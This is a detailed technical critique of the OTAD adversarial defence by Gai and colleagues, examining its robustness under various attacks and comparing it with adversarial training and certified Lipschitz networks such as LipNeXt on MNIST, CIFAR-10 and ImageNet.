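Clean accuracy hardly changes as the number of images per class falls from 50 to 10, but it drops below 10. One would expect this with ten neighbours, because ten images per class are just enough for all the neighbours to be of the right class. With five images per class, at least five of the ten neighbours must be of the wrong class, and with one image, at least nine must be.

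Without an attack, interpolation still works fairly well when the neighbours come from different classes. With one image per class, a vote would be a ten-way tie, and breaking it at random would be right at most 10% of the time. Interpolation is right 24.2% of the time, so the weights carry information about which neighbour matters. However, this variant is least robust when interpolation has to decide the answer. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the trained replacement falls to 16.5% with five images per class and to almost nothing with one.

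The solver's results under BPDA don't show the same collapse. Either the solver is much more robust than its replacement, or BPDA is a much weaker attack than AutoAttack.

Using ten images per class instead of fifty reduces memory use from 62.2 GB to 12.3 GB. The solver still takes around 10 to 13 seconds per image for every subset, because the program always has ten neighbours.

### Attacking the choice of neighbours

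An attacker can get OTAD-T to classify the dog as a cat by making the search return ten cats, without attacking the interpolation itself. Gai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four metric networks, using a PGD attack that disrupts the features each network computes, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Metric network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy when the metric network is attacked (%) |
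|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 3 blocks | 91.2 | 9.5 |
| One attention block | 60.6 | 49.6 |
| Convolutional network, 2 layers | 58.3 | 9.8 |
| Vision transformer, 1 block | 49.3 | 35.8 |

The version with the residual metric network had scored 86.1% under BPDA at the same budget. The most damaging attack sets the upper bound on robust accuracy, so this version's true robust accuracy is at most 9.5%, apart from the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images. The version with the attention block is far more accurate under attack, but the block lowers clean accuracy by 30 points.

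The table doesn't show an exact exchange of accuracy for robustness, since the convolutional network is poor at both. But the only accurate metric network is also the one that an attacker defeats most completely, and a short calculation explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Let $L_\psi$ be the Lipschitz constant of the metric network. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves $\psi(x)$ by at most $L_\psi\epsilon$, so the previous section's certificate for neighbours that agree on a class now gives the radius

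$$\frac{D_{\text{other}}-D_K}{2L_\psi}.$$

Here $D_K$ and $D_{\text{other}}$ are the same distances as before, but measured between the metric network's features. Suppose these features have length 1, as they do for ImageNet, and the difference between the two distances is 1. To certify a radius of 36/255, $L_\psi$ must then be at most about 3.5. With $L_\psi = 100$, the certified radius is only 0.005.

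The metric network therefore has to separate the classes while changing slowly with its input. This is the original problem of building an accurate Lipschitz classifier, which OTAD-T has moved from the classifier to the neighbour search. Gai and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between neighbour quality and robustness, and suggest using a robust metric network. This could work, but the metric network would then need adversarial training or a Lipschitz constraint, the methods that OTAD was supposed to improve on.

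They also say that the combined system is hard to attack when the attacker doesn't know the metric network. Keeping this network secret is weak protection, because the attacker could train a similar one on the same public data and try perturbations that fool it on the combined system.

#### Why the other attacks miss this weakness

BPDA runs OTAD-T unchanged but takes its gradients from the original transformer. The resulting perturbation is designed to mislead the transformer, whose blocks don't process the test image, and it may leave the neighbours unchanged. Tripling the budget from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers accuracy under BPDA only from 86.1% to 79.9% with the residual metric network, and from 59.0% to 57.9% with the attention block. These drops are so small that the attack is probably following the wrong gradients.

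The MNIST results independently suggest that BPDA overstates plain OTAD's robustness. At a budget of 3, plain OTAD keeps 94.7% accuracy under BPDA but only 41.6% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An attack with useful gradients should do at least as well as one without them. Accuracy under Square Attack fell from 56.3% with 500 queries per image to 41.6% with 2,000, so this attack may not have found the worst perturbations either.

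Gai and colleagues argue that hidden gradients do not explain OTAD-T-NN's robustness, because its trained replacement for the solver is differentiable and it still scores 76.3% under AutoAttack. This rules out the solver as the only thing hiding the gradient. But the model still searches for neighbours, and the result of that search stays constant until one image replaces another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient-based parts of AutoAttack can therefore use how the feature changes for fixed neighbours, but have no gradient for changing the neighbours. The attack on the metric network does have that information. The 9.5% applies to the solver version, but OTAD-T-NN uses the same neighbours, so 76.3% is very likely a large overestimate of its robustness too.

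### How much robustness interpolation adds

One experiment measures the contribution of interpolation directly. Gai and colleagues trained the replacement network on a mixture of two targets, the solver's solution and the feature that the original transformer gives the same image:

$$\alpha\,\|\text{output}-\text{solver's feature}\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|\text{output}-\text{transformer's feature}\|^2.$$

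The network is trained to reproduce the solver's solutions when $\alpha = 1$ and is trained without them when $\alpha = 0$. The architecture and inputs stay the same, so a difference in robustness should come from the targets. The revised version of the paper tests this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5.

| Accuracy (%) | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
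| Without attack | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Under AutoAttack | 76.3 | 71.7 | 65.8 |

Training on the solver's solutions adds 10.5 points, and the remaining 65.8 don't depend on them. Gai and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the robustness is "primarily derived from the convex integration problem" and that without the solver's solutions the network "becomes vulnerable to attacks again". The more natural explanation for most of the robustness is that the three networks share the same set of neighbours, which AutoAttack has trouble changing.

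The conclusion fitted the results in the first version of the paper better. In that version, the same experiment used plain PGD, and accuracy under attack fell from 60.2% at $\alpha = 1$ to 19.7% at $\alpha = 0$. The network's clean accuracy was only 62.2%, which matches the variant with the attention block. A less accurate metric network returns more mixed neighbours, so it makes sense that interpolation mattered more. The later version changed the metric network, the transformer and the attack but kept the sentence about renewed vulnerability.

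Another result from the revised version fits this explanation. With the attention block, OTAD-T-NN scores 60.4% under BPDA but only 31.3% under AutoAttack, a much larger drop than with the residual metric network (85.8% to 76.3%). In this case the replacement was trained on solutions for the residual network's neighbours, so some of the drop may come from using it on a different kind of neighbour.

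### Choosing the smoothness constants

On MNIST, Gai and colleagues varied $L - l$, the difference between the largest and smallest stretch that the interpolation allows. They measured accuracy with and without a BPDA attack at a budget of 3. They also measured a relative error, defined as the squared distance between OTAD's feature and the residual network's feature for the same image, divided by the squared length of the residual network's feature.

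The best setting was an $L - l$ slightly below 5.6, the estimated local Lipschitz constant of the residual network. Smaller values narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Larger values lowered both accuracies and increased the relative error.

The two-point example in the previous section explains both effects. A small $L$ forces the features of nearby digits closer together than the network puts them, while with a large $L$ the training data hardly determine the features of points between those digits.

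The main MNIST experiments use $l = 0$ and $L = 2$, well below the recommended 5.6. Clean accuracy is 96.3%, about two points lower than with the residual network alone.

### Residual and plain networks

If OTAD works because residual networks learn optimal pairings, it should work less well with a plain network, which has no connections around its blocks. Gai and colleagues tested this with five-block fully connected networks, using a Square Attack with 500 queries and a perturbation budget of 3 on MNIST and 2 on Fashion-MNIST. The figures are in per cent.

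| Data and network | Network alone | OTAD, no attack | OTAD, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, residual | 98.2 | 96.3 | 56.3 |
| MNIST, plain | 98.5 | 97.2 | 59.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, residual | 90.3 | 85.4 | 56.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 90.4 | 86.0 | 47.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST the residual network is 8.5 points more robust, a gap too large to put down to sampling error with 1,000 images. On MNIST the plain network is three points more robust, which could be chance. Gai and colleagues take the Fashion-MNIST result as evidence that residual connections help with more complex data, but two data sets are very little evidence for that, and differences between training runs could also have affected the results.

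The plain networks' success is hard to reconcile with the theory. In Gai and Zhang's earlier measurements on CIFAR-10, plain networks almost never paired inputs with features optimally. If OTAD depended on optimal pairing, the plain versions should fail badly, but they don't. Perhaps the features of each class lie so close together that the pairing within a class hardly matters. Or the algorithm may compensate for non-optimal features by lowering $l$ below zero. Counting how often $l$ falls below zero would help to decide between these explanations.

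### Classes that overlap

The full results of the synthetic test mentioned earlier, with Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions, show what happens when choosing neighbours by distance works poorly. Gai and colleagues drew the cluster centres at random from a sphere of radius 1 and generated 50,000 training points around them. The table also includes typical distances between points of the same class and between points of different classes, derived from this set-up. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attack is BPDA at a budget of 1.

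| Spread | Distance, same class | Distance, different classes | Network alone | OTAD, no attack | OTAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 75.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 35.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 89.3 | 70.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 14.6 |
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 12.2 |

OTAD's clean accuracy falls from 100% to 48.3%, but the network's own accuracy also falls to 51.7% by the last row, so most of that loss comes from the overlap between the classes. The loss due to OTAD is greatest at an intermediate spread of 0.3, where it is about 20 points.

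The distances between points explain the pattern. At a spread of 0.3, points of the same class are typically 4.8 apart and points of different classes 5.0, but individual distances vary by about 0.3. Distance is therefore a poor guide to class, and the ten nearest neighbours are often a mixture of classes. The network does better because it can learn the few directions in which the class centres differ and ignore the noise in the others. At a spread of 0.6, the classes overlap even along those directions, and neither method can classify the points well.

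Gai and colleagues present this as a limitation of OTAD for difficult data. They say OTAD needs a constant-dimension network that works well and neighbours that are informative. On CIFAR-10, a transformer works well, but the neighbours chosen by $\ell_2$ distance are not informative, so OTAD-T depends heavily on its metric network.

### A bound for the attention layers

OTAD-T-NN is built from attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant. Gai and colleagues therefore prove a bound for inputs of limited size. Write the input as a matrix $X$ with one row for each of its $N$ tokens and $D$ numbers per row, and suppose the sum of its squared entries is at most $M^2$. Let the layer have $R$ heads, which are separate attention operations run side by side, and suppose the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $M_\theta$.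 The layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most

$$\sqrt{R}\,M_\theta^2\left(\frac{M_\theta^2}{\sqrt{D/R}}\,M^2\big(\sqrt N+1\big)+\sqrt N\right).$$

The two terms in the bracket come from the two ways a token can affect the output. Each output is a weighted average of tokens, so moving a token moves the average even if the weights stay fixed, which gives the $\sqrt N$. Moving a token also changes the weights, and that matters more when the tokens are far apart. The proof bounds this effect by the variance of the tokens, which is at most $M^2$. In the earlier example with tokens $0$, $r$ and $-r$, the rate of change $(1+2r^2)/3$ splits in the same way into $1/3$, the weight on the moving token, and $2r^2/3$, the variance.

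Since $M_\theta$ enters the first term to the fourth power, halving it makes that term 16 times smaller. Gai and colleagues use this to argue that weight decay should make the trained replacement more robust. They add that the solver's solutions are confined to a small region and so are easy to learn, which leaves more room for weight decay to shrink the weights. This is plausible, but the bound is too loose to confirm it. With 21 tokens of length 1, a single head and $D = 2{,}048$ (the dimension used for CIFAR-10), identity weight matrices each have a Frobenius norm of about 45, and the bound is roughly 11 million. The identity does not stretch vectors at all, and the same proof with spectral norms would give a bound of about 7.

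Even a Lipschitz constant of 7 per layer would give only a weak robustness guarantee. A layer that adds its output to its input can then have a constant of 8, and six such layers together can have a constant of 8^6, or about 262,000, before counting the feed-forward layers between them.

The theorem also does not cover the neighbour search. It compares outputs for two nearby sets of 21 tokens, which is the right comparison as long as a perturbation moves only the query's token. If the perturbation replaces one neighbour with another, both the embedding and the feature in that token change, and the change in the input is as large as the distance between two training images.

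## Comparison with adversarial training and with certified networks

Gai and colleagues conclude that OTAD "can outperform other robust models on diverse datasets". They ran all the tests themselves, comparing OTAD with adversarial training, purification and Lipschitz networks by measuring each classifier's accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. The attacks are limited in the $\ell_2$ norm, the distance OTAD is built on.

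### MNIST

The table gives accuracies in per cent on handwritten digits, at the largest perturbations tested. SOC+ is a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network whose layers use the exponential series described earlier. The $\ell_\infty$-distance network is another Lipschitz design, in which each unit computes the $\ell_\infty$ distance between its input and its weights. APE-GAN is a purification method. The last column gives accuracy under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that uses random search instead of gradients.

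| Defence | No attack | PGD or BPDA, budget 3 | Square Attack, budget 3 | Gradient-free Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| APE-GAN | 93.3 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$-distance network | 98.5 | 71.5 | 16.3 | 60.4 |
| SOC+ | 96.0 | 94.9 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| OTAD | 96.3 | 94.7 | 41.6 | 63.2 |

OTAD leads clearly under the two attacks that don't use gradients. Under PGD it is level with SOC+, since the 0.2-point difference between them amounts to two images.

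PGD overstates the robustness of SOC+, just as BPDA does for OTAD. SOC+ is differentiable, so PGD can use its exact gradient, yet SOC+ keeps 94.9% accuracy under PGD and 26.1% under Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores. Raising PGD's budget from 2 to 3 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for SOC+ and 0.5 for OTAD. This suggests that the attack doesn't use its whole budget, perhaps because its steps are too small. Small steps would still be enough to fool a network whose scores change steeply with the input, which would explain why the same attack defeats the adversarially trained network.

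The other two attacks have weaknesses as well. Under Square Attack, the $\ell_\infty$-distance network keeps 14.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2 and 16.3% at 3, although the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does. The Carlini-Wagner search was limited to 850 evaluations, and estimating a single gradient by changing each of the 784 pixels in turn takes 785.

Adversarial training does badly here partly because Gai and colleagues limited the change to each pixel during training to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 3 can turn nine pixels from black to white. The MNIST comparison includes no network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

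### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Gai and colleagues did train networks against both kinds of perturbation. The table shows some results, in per cent, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training. The adversarially trained networks in the table are all ResNet-18s. OTAD-T-NN uses the small residual network to choose neighbours.

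| Defence | No attack | PGD or BPDA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP, trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 89.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| PGD training, trained for $\ell_2$ | 89.7 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| TRADES with AWP, trained for $\ell_2$ | 89.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| DiffPure | 88.1 | 83.5 | 74.3 |
| SOC+ | 77.8 | 45.9 | 41.8 |
| OTAD-T-NN | 91.1 | 85.8 | 76.3 |

DiffPure is the diffusion-based purification method of Nie and colleagues.

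OTAD-T-NN leads networks adversarially trained for $\ell_\infty$ by 13.8 points and those trained for $\ell_2$ by 4.6. Two thirds of the larger lead therefore comes from the mismatch between the training and attack norms. Gai and colleagues include the mismatched networks to test defences against unseen attacks, which is reasonable, but the matched rows show how well adversarial training works when the threat is known.

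The remaining leads are small for a test of this size. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The two-point lead over DiffPure could easily be chance if the methods were tested on different samples. The 4.6-point lead is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

The adversarially trained baselines seem sound for their size. Chiron and colleagues independently trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and found 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, close to the 63.0% in the table. But Gai and colleagues started from the same base models that OTAD uses, and their small transformer was a poor choice of baseline. In the $\ell_2$ tests it scored between 3.8 and 9.3 points below the ResNet-18 with the same training method. Adversarial training can do better than any of these baselines with larger networks and more data.

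The Lipschitz baselines are even weaker. Both designs date from 2021, and the $\ell_\infty$-distance network, which was built for a different norm, has only 1.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A more recent network from Chiron and colleagues, with a Lipschitz constant of 4, has almost the same clean accuracy as SOC+ (78.2%), but its accuracy under the same attack and budget is 51.8%, ten points higher than that of SOC+. The comparison with SOC+ therefore shows how far OTAD is ahead of one older network, but it is much weaker evidence about Lipschitz networks in general.

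### Cells and wine

OTAD also beats adversarial training on the gene activity of retina cells, with accuracy under attack of 73.9% versus 67.9%. OTAD's clean accuracy is already five points higher, which accounts for most of the difference. The adversarial training again used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the attack used $\ell_2$.

The red wine task is to predict a quality score from 11 measurements. Gai and colleagues report three measures of error at three budgets, and OTAD has the lower error in six of the nine comparisons. Adversarial training has the lower mean squared error at budgets of 0.1 (0.408 against 0.444) and 0.2 (0.440 against 0.464), while OTAD has the lower at 0.5 (0.519 against 0.544). These results show that OTAD can be used on tabular data as well as images, but they are weak evidence of robustness. The test set has only 320 wines, and the attack was non-adaptive, meaning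 it did not take the defence into account.

### Attacks built for the defence

Athalye and colleagues showed that a defence can look strong against a standard attack merely because one of the defence's steps has no useful gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which Gai and colleagues cite for BPDA, argues more generally that each defence needs to be tested with attacks designed around its own steps, and that running existing attacks is not enough, however many are used.

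The choice of neighbours is the step that matters for OTAD. Gai and colleagues don't mention how gradients treat this step when they describe their AutoAttack test. Their direct attack on the metric network does target it, but the resulting 9.5% doesn't appear in the comparison with other defences, where OTAD-T with the same metric network scores 86.1%.

An attacker can go further against plain OTAD, which finds neighbours by $\ell_2$ distance. Let $x$ be the digit to attack, $\delta$ the perturbation, $x_i$ a training digit that is currently a neighbour and $x_j$ one that the attacker would prefer. The perturbed digit is at least as close to $x_j$ as to $x_i$ if

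$$2\,\langle \delta,\; x_i-x_j\rangle \;\le\; \|x-x_i\|^2-\|x-x_j\|^2.$$

The squared length of $\delta$ cancels, so the condition is linear in $\delta$. Suppose $x_i$ is at distance 6 from the input, $x_j$ is at distance 7, and the two are 8 apart. The smallest $\delta$ that makes them equally close has length $(49-36)/16 \approx 0.81$, well within the MNIST budget of 3.

The attacker can choose ten training digits of another class and require the perturbed input to be closer to each of them than to any other training digit. Finding the smallest such perturbation is a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. If the perturbation is within the budget and the linear classifier assigns all ten digits to the wrong class, the attack is certain to succeed when $l = 0$ and the solver is exact. This is because the new feature is a weighted average of the ten. Choosing the ten digits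 is the hard part. None of the three attacks in the MNIST comparison works this way.

For OTAD-T, the same idea requires gradients through the metric network. The attacker would pull the photograph's features towards those of training images from a chosen wrong class. The test that produced 9.5% was untargeted and only disrupted the features, so a targeted attack that also accounted for the interpolation might do more damage. Gai and colleagues report the untargeted test for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, so they give no ImageNet test of OTAD-T's weakest component, the pretrained transformer that chooses neighbours. Their ImageNet tables also list only OTAD's own variants, so they include no rival method to compare with OTAD-T-NN's 63.6% under AutoAttack at a budget of 2.

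### Current adversarially trained networks

The most robust adversarially trained networks are much larger than a ResNet-18 and train on far more images. Brau and colleagues describe work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) as the state of the art for empirical robustness on CIFAR-10. Those networks reach 74% accuracy under attack at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, compared with about 66.6% for the best network in the original RobustBench paper. OTAD was tested under a different norm, so its 76.3% can't be compared with the 74%.

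Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million images from a diffusion model, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They also fitted a scaling law that predicts robust accuracy from the amount of computation. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, and Brau and colleagues report that reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would need about 12 days for $10^{21}$ operations and about 32 million years for $10^{30}$. The forecast assumes that training methods stay the same, so it supports the search for better methods but does not set a limit on what adversarial training can achieve.

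### Current certified networks

Certified networks have also improved since 2021. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a 1-Lipschitz network without convolutions. Each of its blocks multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of the channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by the transpose of the first matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Only the shifts combine information from neighbouring pixels, and without them clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

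The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, from Hu and colleagues. BRONet is the 2025 network for which Lai, Huang and colleagues devised logit annealing. AOL uses nearly orthogonal layers, and SOC is the layer on which SOC+ is built. "Generated images" means that the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
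|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| SOC | 83 | yes | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

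LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is higher than OTAD-T's 91.2%, so the claim that Lipschitz networks perform poorly even on CIFAR-10 no longer holds.

More data seems to have helped more than better layers. Training on generated images raises BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points without changing its size. With generated images, the older SOC layer is only 0.1 points behind BRONet at this radius. It also certifies more images at 108/255 (0.42) than SOC+ classified correctly under attack at 0.5 in the OTAD paper, so SOC+ is a poor guide to what SOC layers can do. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which implies that each further gain of that size needs twice as much new data as the last.

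When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set.

On ImageNet, certified networks are still far less accurate than ordinary ones. The ordinary transformer behind OTAD-T reaches 79.2% clean accuracy, with no robustness guarantee, while the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, against 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, when both train on the same images, but only 0.5 points higher when BRONet also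 uses generated ones. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might gain from them too.

LipNeXt trains comparatively quickly for its size. One pass through ImageNet takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors for the two-billion-parameter model, and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. This speed comes partly from bfloat16, a number format that keeps about eight binary digits, so rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Hu and colleagues give no bound on the effect of rounding on the certificates, so the certified accuracies are guaranteed only for exact arithmetic. They also shorten the exponential series in their weight updates, but this matters much less. For the smallest updates, the shortened series lengthens a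 vector by at most one part in five million, and the training procedure restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

### Certified accuracy at 36/255 and accuracy under attack at 0.5

LipNeXt's 81.7% is not directly comparable with OTAD's 76.3% or the 71.7% of adversarial training, because it covers perturbations 3.5 times smaller and is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the other two are upper bounds. Even on the same network, a lower bound for the smaller perturbations can be higher or lower than an upper bound for the larger ones.

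Among the networks that Chiron and colleagues trained with fixed Lipschitz constants, certified accuracy at 36/255 can be 10 points higher or 32 points lower than accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, so there is no fixed conversion between the two. Both measures rank these networks in the same order, so either could guide the choice of the constant within one design. They are not interchangeable for comparisons with adversarially trained networks, which have no certified accuracy.

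Results at different radii can sometimes still show which of two networks is more robust, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. If network A's certified accuracy at a large radius exceeds network B's accuracy under attack at a smaller one, A is more robust at every radius in between. The published results don't allow this comparison because they give certified accuracy at the smaller radius and accuracy under attack at the larger.

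LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by about 13 points for each additional 36/255 of radius, so a rough extrapolation puts it at about 49% at 0.5. Its true robust accuracy would then be far above the 9.5% upper bound for OTAD-T with its most accurate metric network. The comparison with adversarial training would remain open, because LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 0.5 could be above or below 71.7%. Computing LipNeXt's certificates at 0.5 and running AutoAttack on it at the same radius would replace this estimate with a lower and an upper bound.

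OTAD has no certified figure for this comparison. Gai and colleagues report none with their main results and describe their appendix as covering other perturbation norms and computational requirements. For plain OTAD on MNIST, one could use the stored training digits to compute the nearest-neighbour certificate derived earlier, without training anything.

### Perturbations of other kinds

Gai and colleagues' main criticism of adversarial training is that it fails against attacks not used in training. Their own CIFAR-10 results support a milder version of this claim. Under AutoAttack in $\ell_2$, the ResNet-18s trained for $\ell_\infty$ score 5 to 9 points lower than those trained for $\ell_2$, and the transformers score 1 to 5 points lower. The collapse on MNIST shows that the loss can be much larger when the test permits changes very unlike those in training.

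An $\ell_2$ certificate also covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but only small ones. If no value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by more than $\epsilon$, the image moves by at most $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon$, or about $55\epsilon$, in $\ell_2$ distance. A certificate of radius 108/255 therefore rules out every attack that changes each value by up to 1.9 levels out of 255, less than a quarter of the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8. The guarantee holds for any attack within the radius, including those not yet invented, but rotations and changes of colour can easily move an image outside it.

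Like DiffPure, OTAD isn't tied to one attack, because it trains without adversarial examples. This doesn't make either method robust to every attack, as the metric-network result shows.

The table collects the CIFAR-10 results. "At most" marks accuracies under attack, which are upper bounds up to sampling error, and "at least" marks certified accuracies. The inference times are averages per image.

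| Method | Proof | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training cost | Cost of a prediction | Other kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (TRADES with AWP, ResNet-18) | None | 89.4 | At most 71.7 at $\ell_2$ 0.5 | About 20 extra gradient computations per update | One pass | At most 62.5 at $\ell_2$ 0.5 when trained for $\ell_\infty$ |
| DiffPure | None | 88.1 | At most 74.3 at $\ell_2$ 0.5 | A diffusion model as well as a classifier | Repeated denoising, then one pass | Not trained for a particular attack |
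| BRONet, with generated images | Yes, in $\ell_2$ | 87.2 | At least 78.3 at 36/255 and 54.5 at 108/255 | Fourier transforms in every layer | One pass | Proof covers small $\ell_\infty$ changes |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | Yes, in $\ell_2$ | 92.7 | At least 81.7 at 36/255 and 55.8 at 108/255 | 512 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic | One pass | Proof covers small $\ell_\infty$ changes |
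| OTAD-T, residual metric network | None reported | 91.2 | At most 9.5 at $\ell_2$ 0.5 | A transformer and a metric network | 1.96 seconds, with a search of the training set | Not trained for a particular attack |
| OTAD-T-NN, same metric network | None reported | 91.1 | At most 76.3 at $\ell_2$ 0.5, before any attack on the metric network | As OTAD-T, plus the solver's answers and a third network | 0.005 seconds, with the same search | Not trained for a particular attack |
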